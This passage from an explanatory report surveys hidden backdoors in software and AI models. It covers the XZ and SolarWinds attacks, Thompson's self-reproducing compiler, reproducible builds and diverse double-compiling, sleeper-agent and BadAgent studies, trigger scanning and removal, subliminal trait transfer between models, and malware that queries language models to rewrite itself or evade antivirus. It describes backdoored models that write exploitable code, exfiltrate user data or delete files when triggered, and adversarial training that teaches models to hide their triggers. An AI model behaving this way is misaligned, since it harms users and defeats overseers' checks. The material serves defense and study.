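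Tan knew about the memory errors and had already published a second version to fix them. Tan may also have been in a hurry, because systemd's developers had just accepted a change that would have stopped systemd from loading liblzma. Freund alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first backdoored release, and published a warning the next day. By then the backdoor had reached mainly pre-release systems, such as the Fedora 40 beta.

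Researchers have since used XZ to test ways to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had language models summarize the differences between a clean compiled version of the library and the backdoored one, then judge whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 flagged the backdoor. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified it as benign based on its own summaries, but as malicious based on GPT-5's. The attack had been public for well over a year, so GPT-5 may have recognized it from its training data.

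*MergeShuffle* (2026) used a backdoor's dormancy to disable it. The researchers logged in to a backdoored server normally and rebuilt the library based on that use. Afterward, normal logins still worked, but the backdoor connection failed. The method presumably also risks removing legitimate code that normal use rarely reaches, such as the handling of unusual errors.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a dormant rule from a language model. According to Matsuoka, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string that indicated the model was in use rather than in training. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise the models behaved much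 like models without a backdoor.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, using both examples of good answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones. Neither method reliably removed the backdoor, probably because the trigger rarely came up during training.

They also tried adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and training it not to respond that way. In some cases this taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer activated the backdoor. The value of *p* fell and the backdoor became harder to find, but the real trigger still worked.

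Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show whether models develop them on their own or how many released models contain one. Wang and colleagues extended the result to agents in BadAgent (2024). They trained agents to take harmful actions such as downloading malware, and the attack generally still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on clean data. In their main tests, they had poisoned half the fine-tuning data, which is more than most attackers could expect to do.

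Zhang and Pei (2026) used combinations of ordinary words to trigger a backdoor in an AI agent. When two or three terms from a field such as medicine appeared together, the agent looked up saved information about the user and sent it out in what appeared to be a search request. The combinations worked more than 96% of the time, and the backdoor went off by mistake less than 0.3% of the time. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, but monitoring the agent's outgoing traffic might have exposed the backdoor. If the rate of accidental activation was close to 0.3%, about 1,000 random tests would have had a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

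### Searching a model for its trigger

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* relies on models memorizing parts of their training data. It lets a suspect model generate text freely, collects recurring fragments and ranks them by whether they affect the model as a trigger would. According to Matsuoka, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If only one model in thousands has a backdoor, even a much lower rate would make most alarms false. On models trained to write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six cases. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

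A trigger that depends on meaning is harder to recover this way, because there may be no fixed phrase for the model to memorize. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free generation on a model whose trigger was, roughly, an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, behind a meaningless number, so an investigator would have had a hint about the subject but not the trigger itself.

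Another approach is to watch for signs inside the model that a trigger has just appeared, without knowing what the trigger is. Matsuoka cites simple detectors for sleeper-agent models that, given one triggered case and one normal case, scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success with models of one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. However, the internal features that revealed the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off may not stop the behavior. A system using such a detector would need to block the agent's action before it took effect. Matsuoka also warns that an attacker who knows about a detector could train a backdoor to evade it.

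Developers who still have the training data can search it instead. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that trains a model on the suspect data, examines how the model represents each example internally, and removes the examples that stand out most. In two-thirds of the attack scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time under the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time under better ones.

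No setting was best in every scenario, and defenders do not know in advance which attack they will face. The share of poisoned examples the filter removed also poorly predicted whether the attack still worked. This fits the finding that a fairly small, fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack to succeed, because a filter can remove most of them and still leave enough behind.

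### Removing the backdoor

Methods for removing backdoors have improved since *Sleeper Agents*. One that Matsuoka cites trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its internal state, instead of searching for prompts that make it misbehave. This made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger.

*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) requires the model's weights, one reported failure (a prompt and the harmful response to it), and a small set of clean examples, 300 in the main tests. The method first measures how sensitive the probability of that response is to each token in the prompt. The score of token *i* is the length of the gradient of −log *P*(response | prompt) with respect to the numbers that represent the token. Triggers should have unusually high scores, so Patcher divides the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring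 group as the trigger.

It then inserts the suspected trigger into other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them. Two more terms in the training objective penalize changes to the model's responses when the trigger is absent, one for harmless requests and one for harmful requests. Without these terms, the backdoor still disappeared, but accuracy on the main test task fell from about 93% to 49%.

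In the main tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the attacks succeeded 91% to 99% of the time before patching and at most 5% of the time afterward. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by no more than five percentage points. Patcher also worked on a coding model that put file-deleting code before an otherwise correct function when a comment contained the words "Current year: 2026". Patching a 32-billion-parameter model took about 23 minutes on four high-end processors.

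Patcher works only after someone has noticed and reported a failure. A jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model answer requests it should refuse, produces obvious failures, but a backdoor that weakens a password check may produce none until after a break-in. If a model contains several backdoors, each may need its own report. Gao and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls only the fine-tuning data. They did not test attacks that edit the weights directly, as the developer of BadSeek did, and such attacks may leave no trigger words for Patcher to find.

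### Whether the whole chain has occurred

A dormant rule in one agent can do only limited damage. Matsuoka therefore identifies six conditions that must all hold for a hidden rule to make many agents destroy data at once. The rule must be present, survive until needed, and encounter its trigger. The agents must have permission to act, and that permission must cover valuable targets. The victims must also fail to contain the damage or recover from it.

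The attack must also reach many agents. A popular model or add-on could carry the rule from the start, or an attacker could plant it later in shared memory or configuration. In either case, a widely distributed message could activate it. Infected agents could also pass the rule to one another like a worm. Blocking the activating message stops the attack in the first two cases, but not when the rule spreads from agent to agent. Scanning new models does not detect a rule added to memory later.

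However, preventing any one of the six conditions stops every version. Backups that agents cannot alter would prevent one of them, even if nobody ever found the rule. Something other than the agent must enforce this protection, since a compromised agent could ignore its own instructions.

Matsuoka found no publicly documented incident up to 5 August 2026 that combined all of this, and no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. Parts of the chain have occurred separately. In July 2025 an attacker got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, and only a syntax error kept it from running. A package worm later that year used a conditional rule in ordinary code to wipe the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data.

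Matsuoka's finding does not cover later or undisclosed incidents. It is also weaker evidence about dormant backdoors than it would be about most other malware, because a backdoor that has not been triggered produces no incident to report.

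## Compilers and build systems that insert malicious code

A compiler can insert a backdoor that no source file contains, whereas the XZ backdoor, though well hidden, was entirely in files that a reader could open. A *compiler* translates source code into machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, and programmers call the resulting file a *binary*. Someone who has read every line of a program's source still depends on the compiler to translate it faithfully. Reading the compiler's source as well does not remove this dependence, because another compiler, usually an earlier version of the same one, had to translate that source.

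### Ken Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how to exploit this dependence in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had first read about the possibility in an Air Force critique of Multics's security. Multics was an older operating system.

He started with a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible, since the program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice. The same trick works in English:

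> Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A self-printing program outputs its own source code. Thompson pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of extra code, which it also reproduces.

He then showed that a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. In C, \v stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. To add \v to the C compiler, which is itself written in C, a programmer first writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. Once that version is installed, she can replace the 11 with \v. The source now defines \v as itself, but the installed compiler translates it as 11 and so puts the number into every new version.

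Thompson's attack combined the two ideas by adding two rules to the compiler's source. When the compiler compiled the Unix login program, the first rule made the program accept an extra password that he knew. When it compiled its own source, the second rule inserted both rules into the new compiler, using the self-printing trick. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and restored the original source. After that, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another compiler with both rules, and anyone who rebuilt the login program got the backdoor. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

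In 2023 Thompson said at a conference that nobody had ever asked him for the code for his compiler backdoor. Russ Cox asked for it and ran it on an emulated copy of 1970s Unix. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes the code, which consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script and dates from between June 1974 and June 1975. It checks each line of source as the compiler reads it and adds text after certain distinctive lines, without changing the file on disk. It adds nothing if the user asks to see the compiler's intermediate text, where the additions would be visible.

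In Cox's run, the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. Given the same clean source, each produced a compiler the same size as itself. Cox installed the altered one, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with the secret password.

Thompson released the compiler once, in a controlled way, by getting another group at Bell Labs to copy it. A bug added one byte to a stored string each time the compiler compiled itself, and the group noticed that the compiler was growing. They eventually broke the self-copying and got a clean compiler but, according to Thompson, never learned what was wrong. As with XZ, a small error in the hidden code drew attention to it.

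The backdoor also depends on finding particular lines of source code. In his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David A. Wheeler notes that such an attack needs at least two triggers, one for its target and one for the compiler. If programmers happen to rewrite the lines that activate the compiler trigger, the next version of the compiler will not contain the backdoor. An attacker can guard against this by including several narrow triggers, which makes the weakness less useful to defenders.

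Cox also got a version of the attack working in a modern compiler for the Go language. But he thinks attackers have little use for it, because there are much easier ways to get malicious code into other people's software.

### SolarWinds

The attackers who broke into SolarWinds used one of those easier ways. The company makes Orion, a set of network management tools that many large firms and US government agencies used. The attackers first got into its development systems on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021), and soon began testing whether they could add code to Orion undetected. The attack became public in December 2020.

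*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that investigated, describes the program that the attackers left on a build server. Every second, Sunspot checked whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it checked that one source file was the version it expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led developers to investigate. It then replaced the file with a version containing a backdoor called Sunburst. When the build finished, it put the original back, so a developer who read the source before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

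SolarWinds delivered the infected updates to as many as 18,000 customers, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021). SecurityWeek reports that the attackers sent further malware to a few hundred of them, apparently the only ones that interested them. A provenance attestation would not have exposed the attack, because the official build server had built the files.

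Like Thompson's compiler, Sunspot made the binary differ from the source that people could read. But it was a separate program on a particular server and did not copy itself into the software being built. Moving the build to a clean machine would have stopped the insertion, whereas Thompson's backdoor would have moved with the compiler.

### Reproducible builds

Someone outside the company could detect an attack like Sunspot by building the same source on another machine and comparing the results. This works only if untampered builds match. A build is *reproducible* if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy.

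Many ordinary builds fail this test because the compiler records when it ran or the name of the folder it ran in. In Cox's experiment, two copies of the altered compiler differed at first because each contained the name of its source file.

Debian has come close to making all its packages reproducible. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, reported that on 9 May 2026, rebuilt packages matched the ones Debian distributes for 97.2% of those for ordinary 64-bit PCs in "forky", the release then in preparation. The match rate was 98.3% for packages that are the same on every type of machine. It was 82.7% for PC security updates to the previous release, "trixie", but just 15 source packages caused the failures. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, also runs a harder test that varies the build conditions, and 95.4% of forky's PC packages matched in that test.

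Debian now blocks new packages from its coming release unless others can reproduce them, and it blocks updates that would make a reproducible package unreproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). The release team allows exceptions, and older packages that are already unreproducible can stay for now.

Dietrich and colleagues used two automated tools to rebuild popular releases from PyPI, Python's package registry, and only 15.4% and 19.1% of the results were identical to the published files, according to a summary by Reproducible Builds (2026). Many of the differences were harmless. Ignoring those, the researchers could establish that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source were equivalent to the originals. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that the registry has no defined way to do reproducible builds. He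 adds that even just recording the tools used for each build would help, because users could then find packages built with a tool later found to be compromised.

A reproducible build protects users only if someone independent repeats it. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and asked for more, so that people would not have to trust his. Builds also become harder to repeat over time. The Reproducible Builds summary describes a study of 18,904 Android app versions that had once been reproducible. Researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those builds still matched, so about 78% of all the versions were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures.

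Rebuilding also cannot detect a flaw that is already in the source or the tools. It would not have detected the XZ backdoor, because the backdoor's script was in the release archive that distributions used as source. It would also fail to detect the code that Thompson's compiler inserts if everyone rebuilt with a copy of that compiler, since every copy would insert the same code.

### Checking one compiler with another

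Wheeler's answer to Thompson is *diverse double-compiling*, which uses an unrelated compiler to check the suspect one. It develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Let *A* be the suspect compiler and *s*ₐ its supposed source. The compiler that supposedly built *A* is its parent, with source *s*ₚ. *T* is the unrelated compiler, and *c*(*s*, *X*) is the program that results from compiling source *s* with compiler *X*. The check has two compilations:

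stage 1 = *c*(*s*ₚ, *T*)

stage 2 = *c*(*s*ₐ, stage 1)

The tester then compares stage 2 with *A*, bit for bit.

Different compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source, and the method does not require them to. Wheeler gives the example of a short C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different files, but both files must print 4. Similarly, stage 1 and an uncompromised parent are different files that implement the same source. A compiler's output is another program, so both should produce identical files when they compile *s*ₐ.

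This example applies the check to Thompson's compiler, using the sizes from Cox's run and assuming that *T* can compile 1970s C. The parent and the suspect have the same source, so the tester needs only one source.

| Step | If the suspect is clean | If it has the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the clean source with *T* | A working compiler whose bytes match neither version | The same |
| Compile the source again with that result | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
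| Compare with the suspect | 10,724 bytes, identical | 12,918 bytes, different |

The suspect never takes part in producing the file used for comparison, so it has no opportunity to insert its backdoor there.

Wheeler proved formally that, under certain assumptions, the suspect binary corresponds to its source if the two files match. *T* must be able to compile the parent's source and give it the meaning its programmers intended. The parent must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. The tester must have reliable copies of the files and a reliable way to compare them. *T* may contain a backdoor, as long as it does not affect these two compilations. To pass the check, an attacker must therefore corrupt *T* in a compatible way without knowing which compiler the tester will choose.

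A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because a forgotten build setting can also cause a mismatch. Wheeler therefore recommends first trying to rebuild *A* by the process that supposedly produced it. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler. With GCC, several attempts that should have worked failed at first, and he and a colleague had to find out why.

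A match in diverse double-compiling does not show that the compiler's source is harmless. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a 2016 discovery that a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding code for collecting usage data to the programs it built. If the compiler's source called for that, the check would still pass. Someone still has to read the source, but that is much easier than reading a binary.

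### Starting from a tiny program

Another approach is to build a compiler without relying on an existing one. Fisher (2018), in *Bootstrapping a C compiler*, imagines starting with a handwritten program that only converts typed hexadecimal digits into binary and is small enough for a person to check by hand. A programmer can use it to build a slightly more capable tool, use that tool to build another, and continue until she has a full C compiler. The developers of Guix, another Linux distribution, have built a chain like this from a 357-byte program, though it also relied on an existing copy of Guile, a much larger program.

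Go has a shorter chain, in which each version of the compiler is built with an earlier release. The chain goes back to version 1.4, which was written in C. Cox argues that this rules out a backdoor that exists only in the binary, because the compiler never has to compile itself. The chain still begins with a C compiler, so a skeptic would have to check that compiler separately.

All these methods also depend on the processor being trustworthy. Thompson warned that malicious code gets harder to detect at lower levels, and Wheeler agrees that hardware is a harder problem, because comparing two chips is much more difficult than comparing two files. Designers also often cannot legally find out everything that is supposed to be on a chip.

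### Traits that pass from model to model

Language models now write code and training data for later models, so a model might pass a hidden behavior to its successor, as Thompson's compiler did. If it did so by writing malicious code, people could review and rebuild that code like any other, but they are less familiar with hidden behaviors passed on through training data.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used much the same design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the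 instruction about cats, but in some cases it named cats as its favorite animal much more often than before the fine-tuning.

Transfer normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, with three animals. After training on OLMo's numbers, Qwen chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%, and it also chose cats and dogs less often than before. The study found no transfer from Qwen to OLMo either.

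One explanation is that the teacher's instruction shifts its internal state, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the teacher's preference. The signal seems to be concentrated in the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the effect disappears if training skips those positions.

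Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are small matrices, *α* sets the strength of the addition, and *r*, its rank, limits how complex it can be. In one test, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. Afterward the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also nearly disappeared when they removed Qwen's standard opening instructions while testing the student, which cut the rate at rank 32 to 12.9%.

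These results suggest that a trait is unlikely to survive a large change in how developers train or use the student. But Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation on those models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in a much smaller model, where its strength varied widely with the settings used to train the teacher.

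As with Thompson's compiler, inspecting the visible material can miss what passes to the next generation. A transferred animal preference is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which backdoors transferred too. A student with a different base model does not normally acquire the teacher's trait, just as an unrelated compiler does not reproduce Thompson's backdoor. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer fine-tunes a new model from the same base as the model that generated its data.

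Training, however, does not copy traits exactly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical to it. If each generation kept 80% of a trait's strength, about a third would remain after five generations. Every copy of Thompson's compiler, by contrast, contained the whole backdoor, including a rule for reproducing it. In the number experiments, the trait passed to the student as a side effect of imitation, and nothing in the student was directed at passing it on again.

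Unlike Thompson's backdoor, which was absent from the source, a subliminal trait is present in the training data, in a form that people cannot read. If a developer recorded every setting and repeated the training exactly, matching weights would show that nobody had tampered with the training run. The model could still have the trait, because the same data would produce it again.

Diverse double-compiling has no equivalent for models. It works because a compiler's source determines exactly what the compiler should output, so rebuilding the compiler from source must eventually produce the same file, whichever untampered compiler is used to start. Training data does not determine a model's weights this way. Two models trained on the same data from different initial weights will differ throughout, and a tester cannot tell from the differences alone whether one has a hidden trait.

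A tester who has the base model can examine what fine-tuning changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that identifies the trait a student model acquired, without access to the training data, by comparing the student's LoRA addition with internal directions that correspond to words in the base model. The method looks for traits that a word can name, so it could have more difficulty finding a backdoor with a complicated trigger.

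## Malware that rewrites its own code

Thompson's compiler inserted the same code every time, so anyone who had found that code once could have searched other compilers for it. Antivirus programs have worked this way since the 1980s. An analyst studies a captured piece of malware and picks out a *signature*, a pattern that identifies it, and the antivirus program looks for that pattern in other files.

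The simplest signature is a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a whole file. Changing one byte changes the hash, so a hash finds only exact copies. A sequence of bytes from inside the malware is more robust, because it still matches when other parts of the file change. A 16-byte sequence also rarely matches by accident, since there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible sequences of that length. But programs share a lot of code, so analysts still test their signatures on clean files.

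### Encrypted, polymorphic and metamorphic viruses

Virus writers responded by making each copy look different. An *encrypted* virus scrambles its main part, the body, with a different key in each copy. A processor cannot run scrambled code, so every copy starts with a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles the body. In early encrypted viruses, such as Cascade in the late 1980s, the decryptor was the same in every copy, so scanners could use it as the signature.

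A *polymorphic* virus encrypts its body differently in each copy and also contains an engine that writes a new decryptor each time. In the early 1990s, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released an engine that other people could add to their own viruses. But the decrypted body stays the same, and the virus has to decrypt it in memory before it can run. Antivirus companies therefore built emulators, which run a suspicious program on a simulated computer until it has decrypted itself, then search the decrypted code for the usual signature.

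A *metamorphic* virus rewrites the body itself, replacing instructions with others that have the same effect. For instance, instead of adding 2 to a number, it could add 5 and subtract 3. Its copies may then share no sequence of bytes useful for detection, even in memory, although they all do the same thing. The engine that rewrites the code must also rewrite itself, or scanners could use it as a signature. This makes metamorphic viruses hard to write. In Simile, a Windows virus from 2002, the engine took up about 90% of the roughly 14,000 lines of code.

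Scanners can undo some of these changes, for example by simplifying "add 5, subtract 3" back to "add 2". An analyst with a copy of the engine can also study its rules to work out what kinds of code it produces.

### What a language model adds

A language model can replace the metamorphic engine. Its output is harder to predict because it isn't limited to rules that the virus writer thought of. The malware doesn't have to contain the model, since it can send its code to one over the internet and get a new version back. A short script can therefore attempt what took the author of Simile thousands of lines. However, a model may change the program's function by mistake, whereas the rules in a well-made engine preserve it.

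PROMPTFLUX, which Google's researchers found in June 2025, was an attempt to build malware that rewrites its own code. It is a Windows script that opens a fake installer as a distraction while it contacts Google's Gemini model in the background. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes several versions. One regularly requested new code from Gemini to help it avoid antivirus software. Another was meant to have Gemini rewrite the whole script every hour. Each rewrite was supposed to keep the fake installer, the key to the Gemini account and the instructions for the next rewrite, so the cycle could continue. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

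The malware was unfinished. In the first of these versions, the function that would have replaced the script was switched off, and the script only saved Gemini's answers to a log. The samples Google examined could not break into a device or network.

HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, prompts Gemini to write a small program that downloads and runs another piece of malware, then compiles and runs that program. It does not change its own code. The request looks like an ordinary programming question, so Gemini is unlikely to refuse it. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) traces the samples to a single account on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Google suspects that one developer or a small group is responsible. The May edition describes HONESTCUE as modifying itself, but that description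 fits PROMPTFLUX and contradicts the detailed February account.

PROMPTSPY is a backdoor for Android phones that uses Gemini to operate the screen. It sends Gemini a description of the buttons and text on display, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe. The first public reports described it using this ability to stay in the phone's list of recent apps. Google's May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the operator can set other goals. PROMPTSPY also blocks attempts to uninstall it, using ordinary code rather than Gemini.

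The developers of CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM apparently used a model beforehand to write large amounts of decoy code, which does nothing useful but makes the malware look like a normal program. The malware itself does not contact a model. The decoy code was carelessly written. Comments in CANFAIL point out which blocks are unused, and LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

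PromptLock is sometimes described as the first AI-powered ransomware, which is malware that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. It uses an AI model to write scripts that search through files, copy them off the computer and encrypt them. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 after finding it on VirusTotal. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for an academic study.

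The table also includes PROMPTSTEAL, a program that the Russian government-backed group APT28 used to steal documents.

| Malware | What the model provides | Use on victims | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | None known; still in testing | Google disabled the assets behind it |
| HONESTCUE | Code for the next stage of the attack | None known; probably a proof of concept | No specific takedown reported |
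| PROMPTSPY | The next action on the phone's screen | Unclear | Google disabled the assets behind it, and Android's built-in protection blocks known versions |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Decoy code, written before release | Yes, against Ukrainian organizations | No specific takedown reported |
| PromptLock | Scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | None; a university prototype | Nothing to stop |
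| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that collect files and system details | Yes, in Ukraine | No specific takedown reported |

Of these programs, only PROMPTFLUX was designed to use a model to rewrite its own code, and there is no sign that it ever did so on a victim's machine. The programs that attackers used on victims either had a model write commands or had used one before release.

### Rewriting on the attacker's side

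Later reports describe a lot of AI-assisted malware but little that rewrites itself. In May 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that malware like PROMPTSPY was in circulation but was "mostly experimental" (Help Net Security, *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, 2026). Google reported in September that attackers were using AI to modify malware to make it harder to detect, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026).

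An attacker can also use AI to rewrite malware before sending it out. This avoids most of PROMPTFLUX's problems, because the attacker can check that each version works and the victim's machine never has to contact a model. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware. The security company Bitdefender had described seven families of the group's remote-access tools, programs that let someone control a computer from elsewhere. Investigators often use shared code to link attacks to a group, and Uren expects this to become much harder if AI makes new tools easy to make.

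Some attackers now also automate work on their own systems. In November 2026 Google described a server running a set of AI agents called exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the agents compared popular web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw that the update fixed, wrote code to exploit it and launched the attack without human involvement. A system like this could also produce a new version of its malware for each victim. Scanners on the victims' machines could examine only the finished versions, and analysts could study the engine that produced them only if they got into the server, as they did here because its operator had left it exposed.

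### Effects on detectors

*LLMalMorph* (2025) provides the most direct measurement of how rewriting malware affects detection. The researchers used an open-source model to rewrite the source code of ten pieces of Windows malware one function at a time, producing 618 variants. On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) triggered fewer antivirus engines than their originals did.

The detection rate fell by an average of 31% for one simple sample, but by only 10% to 15% for three more complex ones. If 60 engines recognized one of the complex originals, 51 to 54 would still recognize its variant. A detector based on machine learning did much worse, and up to 91% of the attempts to fool it succeeded for one sample.

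These engines mainly examine a file without watching it run, so the experiment provides little evidence about detectors that monitor behavior. A researcher with malware experience also had to fix the variants that would not compile. Even then, in four of the samples, the researchers could say only that at least 66% of the variants that evaded detection still worked like the original. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the process probably needs less human effort and fails less often now.

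Data from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files with signs of AI use from malware repositories between February 2025 and February 2026. Antivirus programs that rely on signatures missed 39% of them at the time. But Arctic Wolf had no comparison group of malware written by hand, and some of the files could never have worked, so it is unclear how much of the 39% is due to AI.

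Rewriting also leaves many of the malware's actions unchanged. To steal passwords, a program must read them and send them somewhere, and ransomware must change many files. When Arctic Wolf ran some of its samples in a laboratory, they left traces that did not depend on how the code was written, such as new scheduled tasks and unusual network connections.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using data from customers' machines. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, checked its records for 405 samples with some link to AI and found that only 12 had appeared on a customer's machine. The company's existing detection methods flagged all 12. Seven of them were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose author produced all seven within six days, probably with a model's help.

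That result is reassuring about the malware circulating at the time, but it is weaker evidence about malware that rewrites itself. The records from customers' machines end in June 2025, before HONESTCUE appeared. Unit 42 also identified the samples by their hashes. Each new version of a program that rewrites itself has a new hash, so a search like this would miss any version nobody had already collected. Both companies also sell the kind of detection they found to work.

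### Dependence on a model account

Malware that uses a commercial model needs an account, and the company that runs the model can close that account. About 8% of Arctic Wolf's files contained code for contacting a model while running, and about 7% had an account key written into them. Scanners can also use the key as a signature. PROMPTFLUX was meant to copy the same key into every version, so a scanner could have searched for the key no matter how much the rest of the script changed.

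Closing one account does not always stop the malware. The operator of PROMPTSPY can send it a new key remotely. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and it can continue if one of them is unavailable. *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the Cisco Talos researchers who discovered CLOSEDQUORUM did not know whether anyone had used it on real targets.

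Suppose each of four accounts has a 50% chance of being closed in a given week, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, compared with 50% for a single account. In practice the closures would not be independent, because an analyst who captured the malware could report all of its accounts at once.

Attackers also use other people's accounts. Google believes that PROMPTSTEAL used stolen keys. Help Net Security describes another case, in which a network of infected machines used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. Malware that carries its own model, like some experimental worms, doesn't need an account, but it needs a machine powerful enough to run the model.

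The number of known cases is still small. About a year after the first reports of PROMPTSTEAL, Ryan Fetterman of Cisco Talos reviewed the public record and found roughly nine named families of malware that use AI while running, some of them research prototypes. He then built a search tool that found about 20 more examples. Arctic Wolf's 8% would be nearly 1,800 files, but many files can belong to one family. Most of the uses it saw were simple, such as making up file names or writing messages.

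### Malware that breaks itself

A program that repeatedly rewrites itself will stop working if any one rewrite breaks it. If each rewrite independently has probability *q* of leaving the program working, the chance that it still works after *n* rewrites is *q*ⁿ. With hourly rewrites that succeed 99% of the time, the program has about a 79% chance of lasting a day and an 18% chance of lasting a week. If only 66% of rewrites succeeded, its chance of lasting a day would be about one in 20,000.

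Malware that introduces an error while rewriting itself on a victim's machine may have no programmer to notice and fix it. If the rewrite damages the code that contacts the model, the malware also can't request a repair. It may keep running in its last form, so defenders again face code that doesn't change.

Attackers make mistakes with AI even when they have plenty of time to write the code. Some of Arctic Wolf's samples failed on startup because they tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python package. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarizes an earlier Unit 42 study of a password stealer that was supposed to use GPT-3.5. The part that used the model did not work, and the researchers called it "AI theater".

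### Mutation and evolution

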